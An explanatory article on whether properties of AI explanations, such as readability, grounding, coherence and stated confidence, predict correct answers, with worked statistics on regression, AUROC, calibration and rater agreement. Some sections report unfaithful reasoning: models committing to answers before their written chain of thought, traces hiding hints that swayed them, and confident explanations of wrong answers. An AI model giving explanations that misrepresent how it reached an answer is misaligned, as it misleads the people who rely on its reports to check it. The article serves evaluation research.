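# Which measurable properties of AI explanations predict whether the explained answer is correct

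## Explanations, answers and the properties that are measured

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually give reasons along with their answers. Researchers score these explanations on properties such as how easy they are to read, how closely they keep to the evidence and how certain they sound. They then test whether the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A property "predicts" correctness when the two are statistically associated. Showing that clearer writing or better use of evidence makes an answer right would require separate evidence.

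The link between an explanation's properties and the correctness of its answer matters most to people who cannot check the answer. A patient who asks whether two drugs can be taken together, for example, gets a yes or a no and a paragraph of reasons. Without an answer key or knowledge of pharmacology, the patient has only that paragraph to go by. Developers have a similar problem when a system works on questions that nobody has settled. *Explanation as Evaluation* (Groth, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that in fields such as law, medicine and research, evaluators should rate a system's explanations and use the combined ratings as the measure of its performance. That works only if good explanations tend to come with right answers, and there are several reasons they might not.

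### Correct, true, convincing, faithful

People often confuse four questions: whether the answer is correct, whether the explanation's statements are true and its steps valid, whether the explanation convinces the reader, and whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led the model to its answer.

Correctness concerns the answer alone, and in practice it means a match with the accepted answer. This measure is imperfect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 90 statistics exam questions to 15 models and rechecked the answer key for every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right. They found two errors in the key of a high-school exam. They also counted responses as incorrect when a model declined to answer because it could not read an image or lacked a result from an earlier question, so an "incorrect" answer in a study may be a refusal to guess.

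An arithmetic example shows how the other three questions differ. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, imagine someone who works out 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 and reports 11, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 1 + 10 = 11. The correct result is 5.5, since multiplication comes before addition. The last step also adds 10 instead of multiplying by it, a second mistake that is easy to miss. Adding first and then multiplying would give 10. The answer is incorrect and the explanation is false, but it may well convince a reader who has forgotten the convention. It is also faithful, because the person did get to 11 that way. In Kunz and Kuhlmann's other example, 12 divided by 4 is 3 because a pizza cut into 12 pieces gives four people three pieces each. The answer is correct and the explanation is true and helpful, but probably nobody who gives it worked out the division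 by picturing a pizza, which would make it unfaithful.

Researchers use several names for the distinction between convincing and faithful explanations. Kunz and Kuhlmann relay a distinction between persuasive explanations, which suit the reader, and descriptive ones, which reflect the system. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, distinguish plausibility, how well an explanation fits human reasoning, from faithfulness, how well it fits the model's reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, note that most authors use "faithfulness" to mean a text's consistency with its source or its own earlier steps, and only some use it to mean consistency with how the model actually reached its answer. The distinction here uses the second meaning.

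Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, describe a simple test of faithfulness in that second sense, which is to change a step that should affect the result and check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after many such changes, the written steps are weak evidence of how the model reached it. They distinguish faithfulness from validity, which is whether each step is correct and consistent with the other steps and the conclusion, so a trace that accurately records a mistake is still faithful.

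An unfaithful explanation can still help a reader judge whether the answer is correct. A model may produce an answer from a learned pattern and generate reasons for it afterwards. If the source offers little support for that answer, the reasons may be weak, and a careful reader could notice this without knowing anything about how the model works. Faithfulness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to be a useful sign of a correct answer.

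### How answer and explanation come apart

A model can give a right answer with a bad explanation because there are many ways to reach the answer. With four options, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. A model may have seen the question in training, or pick up a cue in the wording that gives away the answer, and write steps that play no part in reaching it. The explanation may also contain an error that the answer doesn't depend on. *CoRA* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly picks the swallow as the animal whose offspring hatch, with near-total confidence, while stating that bats lay eggs.

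Correct answers often come with flawed reasoning, at least in small models and on hard problems. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons (2026)* examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with seven or eight billion parameters and found flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69 per cent of the correct answers, depending on the model. "Flawed" means a score under 0.8 on the paper's scale, so a lower threshold would give a lower share. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a 2024 benchmark, ProcessBench, in which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8 per cent on olympiad-level mathematics. Current models are far stronger than the ones behind either figure, so the exact shares have probably changed, but models can still reach correct answers by accident.

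The reverse case, a wrong answer with a presentable explanation, is more dangerous for the patient with the drug question. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) deliberately produced such cases. He wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer, and made a second version of each by adding an economically irrelevant passage that left the answer unchanged. Thirty-eight models answered both versions. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the added passage reduced the share of correct answers from 0.622 to 0.491 and the share of responses whose reasoning matched the reference solution from 0.579 to 0.459. The share in which the final answer followed from the reasoning shown fell only from 0.859 to 0.846, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

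Both versions of a problem have the same answer and the same solution, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain the pattern. The models misidentified the type of problem early on, then reasoned consistently from that mistake. Checking whether the conclusion follows from the steps therefore detects almost none of these errors. The experiment covers only one kind of induced error, so the check may still help with others.

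### Written before, written after

An explanation that comes before the answer is usually called a chain of thought, and one that comes after it is called post hoc. The order matters because each word a language model writes depends on the words before it. A chain of thought is part of the input from which the model produces its answer. A post hoc explanation comes too late to affect the answer and can at best describe how the model reached it.

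Asking a model to explain its answer can change the answer. In Akimitsu's experiment, adding the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." to the prompt raised the share of correct answers by about six percentage points. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) trained a model to answer and then explain, and also to explain and then answer. When the explanation came first, they scored every candidate answer given the explanation and chose the most likely one. They note that this can improve accuracy while weakening the match between the explanation and the final answer, which is a problem for anyone who wants to judge the answer by its explanation.

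A model may have already settled on its answer before it writes the reasoning that precedes it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict which option the model would end up choosing. They applied the probes at successive points in the chain of thought and compared them with an AI monitor that saw only the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice benchmark that mostly tests recall, the probes could identify the final answer almost from the start, well before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes and the monitor both started near chance and improved roughly together.

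The mismatch was measured by comparing how fast the two methods improved as the text went on. A value near zero means that the text-based method improved about as fast as the probes. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some early commitment remained even on GPQA-Diamond, the harder set. On easy questions, a chain of thought may therefore be closer to a post hoc explanation than its position before the answer suggests.

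### The four properties

Comprehensibility is how easily a given reader can follow the explanation. Studies of reasoning traces tend to call it legibility. The definition specifies a reader because clarity can depend on who is reading, as a small trial by Groth and colleagues shows. They had two AI models rate an explanation of a clinical-trial prediction on a scale from 1 to 5. The explanation was written to be sound but unclear. Both models gave it 3 for clarity under the default instructions and 2 when told to rate it as lay users.

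Grounding is the extent to which an explanation's statements are supported by the question, image or source they refer to. In Lee and Hockenmaier's example of a grounding error, a trace gives Chicago as the birthplace of the drummer Buddy Rich, but the document supplied with the question gives New York. Grounding is close to truth but not the same. A statement that repeats a mistake in the document is grounded but false, and a true statement from general knowledge may have no support in the document.

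Coherence is how well the steps fit together and lead to the stated answer, whether or not they are true. Authors define it differently. Lee and Hockenmaier call a step incoherent when earlier steps have not prepared it, as when a trace includes "Next, we add 42 to 16" without showing where the 42 came from. They count errors of inference under validity instead. Akimitsu judges coherence only by whether the final answer follows from the reasoning. Groth and colleagues use a list of argument qualities in which coherence means that the argument flows, with good transitions. A trace could meet any one of these definitions and fail another, so "coherence" scores from different papers are often not comparable. Lee and Hockenmaier also warn that coherence is more subjective than the other criteria. Two teams annotating the same set of science explanations disagreed on whether an explanation needs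 a step stating that a part of something is present in that thing.

Stated confidence is the level of confidence a model gives for its answer, as a number or in words. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz question about the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI teammate answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence, and another gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87 per cent. Stated confidence differs from the probability that a model assigns internally to its chosen option, which Xiong and colleagues calculate from the model's scores for each answer label. A developer with access to the model can get this probability, but a reader usually sees only the written output.

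### From text to numbers

To test any of these properties, researchers have to turn an explanation into a score. The easiest way is to have a program count words, sentences and quotation marks, or look for entries on a list. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right (2026)* counts tentative words ("might", "could"), insight words ("believe", "think") and contrast words ("but", "however") per 100 words of explanation. Gor and colleagues include many such counts among the 57 properties they extracted from quiz explanations. Counting is fast and exactly repeatable, but it ignores how a word is used. "Could" is counted the same way in "the drug could cause bleeding", which describes a risk, as in "the answer could be aspirin", which expresses doubt. The score also depends on the choice of list, since a hedge that isn't on the list is not counted.

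Readability formulas combine counts into an estimate of how hard a text is to read. The best known, Flesch reading ease, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words).

Higher scores mean easier text. Ordinary prose mostly scores between 0 and 100, with plain English around 60 to 70, though very short words and sentences can push the score above 100. The score measures little of comprehensibility beyond the surface features of the text. It doesn't depend on meaning or word order, so shuffling the words within each sentence leaves it unchanged. A technical term lowers the score even when a specialist finds it clear, while a missing step between short sentences doesn't lower it.

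Text similarity is a common stand-in for grounding, on the idea that an explanation that uses the question's own material will resemble it. The simplest version is the share of the explanation's words that also occur in the question. A more refined one, TF–IDF, gives each word a weight equal to its frequency in the text times the logarithm of (number of texts ÷ number of texts containing the word), so that rare words count for more than "the" and "of". Each text becomes a list of weights, a vector, and the similarity of two texts *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

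cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* ÷ (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²).

Two texts with no words in common score 0, and two with identical weights score 1. Gor and colleagues also use embeddings, vectors from a neural network that places texts of similar meaning near each other, so "physician" can match "doctor". All of these measures capture a text's topic far better than its claims. For example, "The drug is safe in pregnancy" and "the drug is not safe in pregnancy" make opposite claims but differ by only one word. McGee and colleagues compared the topics of explanations and found no evidence that they varied with the outcome of the response, as one would expect if a model that gets a statistics question wrong still writes about the right topic.

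Entailment models, which come closer to testing the claim itself, are neural networks that classify whether one text implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. Given "a dog running in the surf", such a model should classify "a dog is at the beach" as implied. If the first text is the source and the second is a sentence from the explanation, the output is a score for grounding. If the first text is instead the explanation's earlier steps, the output measures whether the sentence follows from them, which is part of coherence. The model may label a sentence as unsupported because it rests on common knowledge. It also passes a sentence copied word for word from the source, even when it is the wrong sentence for the question. Arithmetic and conclusions that draw on several sentences are also difficult for models built on short sentence pairs.

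A related family of scores measures whether the explanation points to the model's answer. In the basic form described by Chan and colleagues, an observer, human or machine, guesses the model's answer with and without the explanation, and the score is the gain in accuracy from having it. The observer tries to match the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. Chan and colleagues require that a good score of this type should not vary with whether the answer is correct, and they use the bare answer, given as its own explanation, as the benchmark for a top score.

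Chen and colleagues object that such scores reward empty explanations, which merely restate the question and answer as a sentence ("Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator"). Their measure, REV, credits only what an explanation adds to that restatement. If *b* is the empty restatement, *r* the explanation and *y* the answer,

REV = log *g*(*y* | *r*, *b*) − log *g′*(*y* | *b*),

where *g* and *g′* are the probabilities that two trained evaluators give to the answer with and without the explanation. If the restatement alone brings the answer to 0.5 and the explanation lifts it to 0.8, REV is log(0.8 ÷ 0.5), about 0.47 with natural logarithms. Here too a wrong answer can come out well, so long as its explanation supplies new reasons in its favour.

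Researchers now usually use AI judges to measure properties that are hard to count. They give a language model the question, the explanation and a rubric that describes what earns each mark. Gor and colleagues had GPT-4o rate qualities, such as the use of specific clues, on a scale from 1 to 5, then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. This method is flexible, but the scores may measure something other than the intended property. Akimitsu's judge had the verified answer and a worked solution, which suits marking reasoning as right or wrong. In a test of whether a property predicts correctness for readers who have no answer key, however, giving the judge the key could influence the property score. Xiong and colleagues withhold the correct answer from their judge for this reason.

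Even when the answer key is withheld, a judge strong enough to solve the question may mark down an explanation on every property because the answer differs from its own. A high correlation between "grounding" and correctness would then partly reflect the judge's skill at the subject. Nwadike and colleagues prefer mechanical checks wherever a task allows them, such as redoing the arithmetic or running a proof through a checker, and treat rubric-based judging as a fallback that yields weaker evidence.

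Human ratings are the natural standard for comprehensibility, because comprehensibility depends on the reader, but they measure truth only as well as the rater's knowledge allows. Kunz and Kuhlmann had three people answer yes-or-no questions about 200 responses written by GPT-4. At least two of the three found an explanation in 137 of the responses, and no two raters agreed that any of these explanations was misleading. It may be that none was, but the result would have been the same if misleading explanations had fooled the raters.

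### Whether raters agree

If two raters give the same explanation different scores, the score depends partly on who is rating. Kunz and Kuhlmann dropped one property, reliance on common-sense concepts, from their study partly because agreement about it was low in a preliminary round. Machine scores also vary with the method used. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 reasoning traces, in all of which a model had switched to a wrong answer after receiving a hint. Each method classified whether the trace acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate was 74.4 per cent with a set of 38 word patterns, 82.6 per cent with the same patterns backed up by a panel of three AI judges, and 69.7 per cent with a single stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models under the combined method and seventh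 under the single judge.

The share of cases on which two raters agree is a poor measure of their agreement, because raters who both say "yes" nearly all the time will agree often by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) ÷ (1 − *pₑ*).

Here *pₒ* is the observed rate of agreement and *pₑ* is the rate expected if the raters answered independently, each keeping their own overall share of yeses. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. By a common convention, values up to 0.20 count as slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 as fair and 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate.

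Young's figures for one type of hint, which appeals to the model's tendency to go along with people, cover 2,034 traces. The combined method and the single judge both returned yes for 1,095 traces and both returned no for 54, so they agreed on 56.5 per cent. The combined method returned yes for about 97 per cent of all the traces and the judge for about 54 per cent, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.97 × 0.54 + 0.03 × 0.46, or roughly 0.537. Kappa is then (0.565 − 0.537) ÷ (1 − 0.537), or about 0.06, which means the two methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

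In this case, in 883 traces only the combined method found an acknowledgement, and in 2 only the judge did. Random error would not produce such a lopsided split. The word patterns register any mention of the hint, while the judge had to decide whether the hint served as a reason, so the two methods measured different things under the same name. Raw agreement can also rank cases in the wrong order. On two other types of hint, the methods agreed on 82.3 and 80.8 per cent of traces, but the type with the higher agreement had the lower kappa (0.35 against 0.42).

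Akimitsu reports that a second AI judge agreed with the first on 97.6 per cent of 2,750 regraded responses. This is raw agreement, so its significance depends on how often the judges give each mark. In his data, 93 per cent of responses were marked as containing an explanation, and two judges marking at random at that rate would already agree on about 87 per cent. Even a high kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, shows only that the judges apply the same standard, and they will also agree closely if both are biased towards fluent prose.

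### One question, two explanations

The instruments can be compared on an invented example. A notice at a ferry dock in Norway reads, "The last boat leaves at six. In winter it leaves at four. The gates close ten minutes before the boat leaves." The question is, "When do the gates close on a day in January?"

One model's answer is ten to four, which is correct, and its stated confidence is 80 per cent. Its explanation is: "January falls in winter, so the winter timetable presumably applies and departure is at four. Subtracting the interval of ten minutes gives ten to four."

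Another wrongly answers "ten to six" and states 95 per cent confidence. Its explanation is: "The last boat leaves at six. The gates close ten minutes before the boat leaves. So the gates close at ten to six."

The judge's marks in the table are what a careful rater might give; the rest is arithmetic.

| Property | Instrument | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Flesch reading ease | 49 | 107 |
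| Grounding | Share of words found in the notice or question | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Grounding | Judge with a rubric, 1 to 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Coherence | Judge with a rubric, 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Stated confidence | Number given | 80% | 95% |

The first explanation has 25 words, 2 sentences and 43 syllables, so it scores 206.835 − 1.015 × 12.5 − 84.6 × 1.72, or 48.6. The second has 23 words, 3 sentences and 25 syllables, and scores 107.1. The explanation of the wrong answer therefore scores higher on comprehensibility. It also scores higher on stated confidence, and the two are equally coherent, since ten to six does follow from a departure at six. If "presumably" counts as a hedge, the right explanation has 4 hedges per 100 words and the wrong one has none, but if only "might", "could" and "perhaps" count, neither has any.

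The two grounding scores rank the explanations in opposite order. Word overlap is higher for the wrong explanation because most of it is copied from the notice. An entailment model checking sentence by sentence might well pass the first two sentences, which appear word for word in the notice, and flag "January falls in winter", which does not. The judge gives the wrong explanation a 2 because it ignores the line about winter. But to recognise that this line applies, the judge has to use the fact that January is a winter month in Norway, which is most of the reasoning needed to answer the question.

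## The statistics of testing one property at a time

The two ferry explanations are too few to show whether grounding, or any other property, predicts correct answers in general. Researchers need hundreds or thousands of answers, each marked correct or incorrect, with its explanation scored for the property. They can then test how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Medical researchers use many of the same methods to test how well a blood or gene marker separates people with a disease from people without it.

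Suppose that a model has given 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct. That is close to the 59.4 per cent that the AI teammates in Gor and colleagues' quiz got right. A judge marks each explanation as grounded or not, with these results:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 480 | 160 | 640 |
| Not grounded | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Of the 640 answers with grounded explanations, 480 (75 per cent) are correct, compared with 120 (33 per cent) of the other 360.

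### One regression per property

Logistic regression converts a score into a probability that the answer is correct. With one property *x*, the formula is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bx*))).

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds, the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being incorrect. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds gives a straight line:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bx*.

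When the property rises by one unit, the log-odds change by the coefficient *b*. This multiplies the odds by exp(*b*), which is called the odds ratio. Software finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed correct and incorrect answers most probable.

For a yes-or-no property, the fitted probabilities equal the observed shares. The odds of a correct answer are 480 to 160, or 3, with a grounded explanation and 120 to 240, or 0.5, without one. The odds ratio is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6, so *b* is log 6, or 1.79, and *a* is log 0.5, or −0.69. Answers with a grounded explanation are only 2.25 times as likely to be correct (75 per cent against 33 per cent), even though the odds ratio is 6.

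For a graded score, the size of *b* depends on the units. If a judge's marks from 1 to 5 are rescaled to 0 to 1, *b* is the change in log-odds between the lowest and highest marks. If *b* is 2, each extra mark adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. The model also assumes that each extra mark adds the same amount to the log-odds. If very short and very long explanations both tended to come with wrong answers, the coefficient for length could be close to zero even though length was informative. Because the model contains no other property, *b* also includes the effect of anything correlated with grounding, such as the question being easy.

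A significance test checks whether a coefficient this far from zero could easily arise by chance. Elkahwagy, Kiriacos and Mansour (2024), in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*, list two common ones. The Wald test divides the coefficient by its standard error, which for a two-by-two table is

√(1/480 + 1/160 + 1/120 + 1/240) = 0.144.

The result is 1.79 ÷ 0.144, or 12.4. If grounding and correctness were unrelated, values beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur only 5 per cent of the time, the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05. The likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the data are under the model with and without the property. Its value here is 168, and the threshold is 3.84.

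A statistically significant coefficient can still be useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 answers, 6,000 of them correct, a property appears in 53 per cent of the explanations of correct answers and 50 per cent of the explanations of incorrect ones. The Wald ratio is 2.9, which is clearly significant, yet answers with the property are correct 61 per cent of the time and answers without it 59 per cent. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* (Jakobsdottir, Gorin and colleagues, 2009) reports the same problem in genetics. A combination of 12 gene variants linked to type 2 diabetes, with *p*-values as low as 10⁻³⁴, ranked a person with diabetes above a person without it only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

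The last step is to turn each probability into a prediction of "correct" or "incorrect", usually with a cut-off at 0.5. The mathematics doesn't require 0.5, and Elkahwagy and colleagues describe the cut-off as the user's choice. In the grounding example, this cut-off turns the 75 per cent probability for grounded answers into "correct" and the 33 per cent probability for ungrounded answers into "incorrect". These predictions are right for 480 grounded answers and 240 ungrounded ones, 720 in all.

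### Five measures of success

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right, here 72 per cent. It means little until compared with the base rate, because anyone who predicts "correct" for every answer will be right 60 per cent of the time without reading an explanation. The gain from grounding is 12 percentage points. In the example with 10,000 answers there is no gain, because both probabilities, 61 and 59 per cent, are above the cut-off, so the regression also predicts "correct" every time.

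AUROC needs no cut-off. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is the probability of winning that bet, with ties counted as half. In the grounding example, 80 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of incorrect ones are grounded. The correct answer scores higher when it is the only one grounded, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The two answers tie when both are grounded or neither is, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. Half of 0.44 is 0.22, so AUROC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70.

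There is no agreed standard for a good AUROC. Elkahwagy and colleagues give a rule of thumb for medical markers in which 0.6 to 0.7 is poor, 0.7 to 0.8 acceptable and 0.8 to 0.9 good. Jakobsdottir and colleagues cite a stricter suggestion that the AUROC should be above 0.75 for screening people already at increased risk and above 0.99 for diagnosing disease in the general population before symptoms appear. Values below 0.5 are also informative. If hedging has an AUROC of 0.30, choosing the answer with fewer hedges from a pair of one correct and one incorrect answer picks the correct one 70 per cent of the time.

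A simpler measure is the difference in mean scores, which is the average score of explanations for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones. For grounding, it is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for explanations written by models that answer questions about images, with a *t*-test to check whether the difference could be due to chance. But the difference alone ignores how widely the scores vary. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.3 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98 when each group's standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.70 when it is 0.4.

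Expected calibration error, or ECE, applies to scores read as probabilities. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (*nₖ* ÷ *N*) × |share correctₖ − average scoreₖ|,

where *nₖ* is the number of answers in bin *k* and *N* the total. A value of 0 means that the scores match the shares. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the result depends on how the researcher draws the bins. Suppose 50 answers have a score of 0.9 and half are correct, while another 50 have a score of 0.5 and 90 per cent are correct. In separate bins, the ECE is 0.4. In one wide bin, the average score and the share correct are both 0.7, and the ECE is 0.

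The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared gap between the score and the outcome, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect:

Brier = (1 ÷ *N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

A lower Brier score is better. It combines calibration and separation in one number, and *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it can be split into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in the example. Resolution is how much the Brier score falls when answers are sorted into groups with different shares correct, which is 0.04 for grounding. Calibration is a penalty for property scores that don't match those shares.

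The table applies all five measures to the same 1,000 answers, with three ways of assigning a probability to each.

| Measure | 60% for every answer | 100% if grounded, 0% if not | 75% if grounded, 33% if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, cut-off 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 72% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Difference in mean scores | 0 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

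Giving every answer 60 per cent is perfectly calibrated but does not separate correct answers from wrong ones. The raw grounding mark, read as 100 or 0 per cent, separates them as well as the fitted regression does, but it is so badly calibrated that its Brier score is worse than that of the constant 60 per cent. The regression keeps the same ranking and replaces 100 and 0 per cent with the observed shares of correct answers. Its ECE is exactly 0 only because those shares come from the same 1,000 answers, and it would have some calibration error on new ones.

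A property can separate correct from incorrect answers well and still be badly calibrated, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that raising every score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged but can ruin calibration. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because the confidence that models state is often on the wrong scale but may still rank answers usefully. Most properties of explanations are not probabilities. A coherence mark of 4 out of 5, for example, does not mean that 80 per cent of such answers are correct, so a high ECE for the raw mark is unsurprising, and a regression can often correct the calibration.

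He et al. scored each explanation for how well it matched the image and for how well it ruled out other answers, then combined the two scores. On A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about images, the product of the scores had a larger mean difference than their average (0.301 against 0.187), but it also had a higher expected calibration error, or ECE (0.184 against 0.084). One likely reason for the higher ECE is that multiplying fractions produces low numbers. Scores of 0.8 and 0.7 have an average of 0.75 but a product of 0.56.

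### When the base rate changes

Now suppose a stronger model answers 900 out of 1,000 questions of the same kind correctly. As before, 80 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of incorrect ones have grounded explanations. So 720 correct and 40 incorrect answers have grounded explanations, while 180 correct and 60 incorrect answers do not.

| | Base rate 60% | Base rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct if grounded | 75% | 95% |
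| Correct if not grounded | 33% | 75% |
| Odds ratio | 6 | 6 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy, cut-off 0.5 | 72% | 90% |
| Gain over always predicting "correct" | 12 points | 0 points |

The odds ratio and AUROC are unchanged because they depend only on the shares of correct and incorrect answers that are grounded. Accuracy rises to 90 per cent, but the property no longer contributes to it. Even ungrounded answers are correct 75 per cent of the time, so the regression predicts "correct" for every answer, grounded or not.

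Accuracy figures and fitted probabilities from weaker models therefore do not apply to stronger ones. The regression fitted to the weaker model would predict "incorrect" for all 240 of the stronger model's ungrounded answers, 180 of which are correct. Its accuracy would be 78 per cent, 12 percentage points lower than always predicting "correct", and its expected calibration error (ECE) would be 0.25.

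The same arithmetic applies in medical screening, where a positive result is less likely to be right when the disease is rarer. *BIMS-GA*, a study of a diagnostic panel for pancreatic cancer, reports that a positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 7.7. In the study's samples, which contained many tumours, 90 per cent of positive results were right. With the same factor, the figure would be 46 per cent in a population where one person in ten has the disease, and 29 per cent where one in twenty has it. As AI models improve, wrong answers become rarer, so the same warning is right less often. In the grounding example, a warning on every ungrounded explanation would be right two times in three for the weaker model and one time in four for the stronger.

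Grounding could still help someone decide which answers to check. For the stronger model, the 240 ungrounded answers include 60 of the 100 errors, while 240 answers picked at random would include about 24. A patient facing a dangerous drug combination might want a warning at a 25 per cent risk of error, but a cut-off at 0.5 would never trigger one at that level.

The AUROC stays at 0.70 only because the example assumes a fixed link between grounding and correctness. A stronger model may write well-grounded explanations for its wrong answers, or make different kinds of errors. If 60 per cent of its incorrect answers were grounded instead of 40, AUROC would fall to 0.60. Researchers therefore have to measure the link again for each new generation of models.

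### Held-out data and many tests

A regression usually performs better on the answers used to fit it than on new ones. With one property and two numbers to estimate, the difference is small. It grows when researchers try many properties, word lists or cut-offs and report the best. On 200 answers, half of them correct, the best of 57 properties unrelated to correctness or to each other would typically reach an AUROC of about 0.60 in either direction by chance.

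The remedy is to choose the properties and fit the model on one set of answers, then test on another. Elkahwagy and colleagues describe the usual options. A split sample sets some of the data aside for testing, which leaves less for fitting and makes the result depend on the split. Cross-validation divides the data into parts and holds out each in turn. External validation tests the model on an entirely separate dataset.

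Xiong and colleagues used cross-validation to predict correctness from surface features of reasoning traces, and they rescaled the features separately within each training portion so that no information leaked from the held-out part. Some of their AUROCs on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, were slightly below 0.5, the lowest at 0.479. Scores below 0.5 rarely occur on the data used for fitting, because a regression can choose the sign of each coefficient to match that data. Their regressions combined many features, which gives more room for overfitting than a single property does.

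Testing many properties also produces false positives. At a threshold of *p* < 0.05, each useless property has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so 57 useless properties would produce 57 × 0.05 = 2.85 false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 95 per cent. Gor and colleagues tested 57 properties at this threshold, and in describing the analysis they mention neither a correction for the number of tests nor a held-out set. Several of their properties overlap, including four readability formulas built from similar counts, so false positives would tend to occur together.

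Three corrections are common. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which for 57 tests gives 0.05 ÷ 57, or about 0.0009. Holm's method compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 ÷ 57, the next with 0.05 ÷ 56 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. Both keep the chance of even one false hit at 5 per cent or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false hits among the reported hits. With 57 tests, the threshold for the fifth-smallest *p*-value is 0.0044 under Benjamini–Hochberg and 0.0009 under Holm.

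Corrections work only if researchers count every test they ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg to all the comparisons, including any the user might prefer to omit. A property as strong as grounding in the worked example, with a Wald ratio of 12.4, would remain significant under any of these methods, but one that passed with *p* = 0.03 before correction probably would not.

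### Repeated answers

Standard errors such as the 0.144 for grounding are valid only if each answer is independent evidence. Answers often aren't independent, because researchers may sample the same question ten times or give one set of questions to many models. Ten answers to an easy question will mostly be correct and probably have similar explanations, so they provide less information than ten answers to ten different questions.

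Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models, give a formula from survey research for the size of the problem:

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the average number of answers per group and *ρ* is how strongly answers in the same group resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With ten answers per question and *ρ* = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. Ten thousand answers are then worth about 2,700 independent ones, and the true standard error is √3.7, or 1.9, times the naive one. The formula is for averages. For a regression coefficient, it gives the full inflation when the property is the same for all answers in a group, and too much when the property varies within the group. In the earlier example with 10,000 answers, the full correction would cut the Wald ratio from 2.9 to 1.5, and the property would no longer be significant.

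Allowing for related questions can roughly triple the standard error of a benchmark score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed standard errors for Anthropic models' average scores with and without this adjustment. On DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

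One remedy is a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within each group. Another is to resample whole groups, as *evalci* does, so that all the answers to a question stay together. Held-out tests also need to keep these answers together, because splitting them between the fitting and test sets means testing partly on questions already used for fitting.

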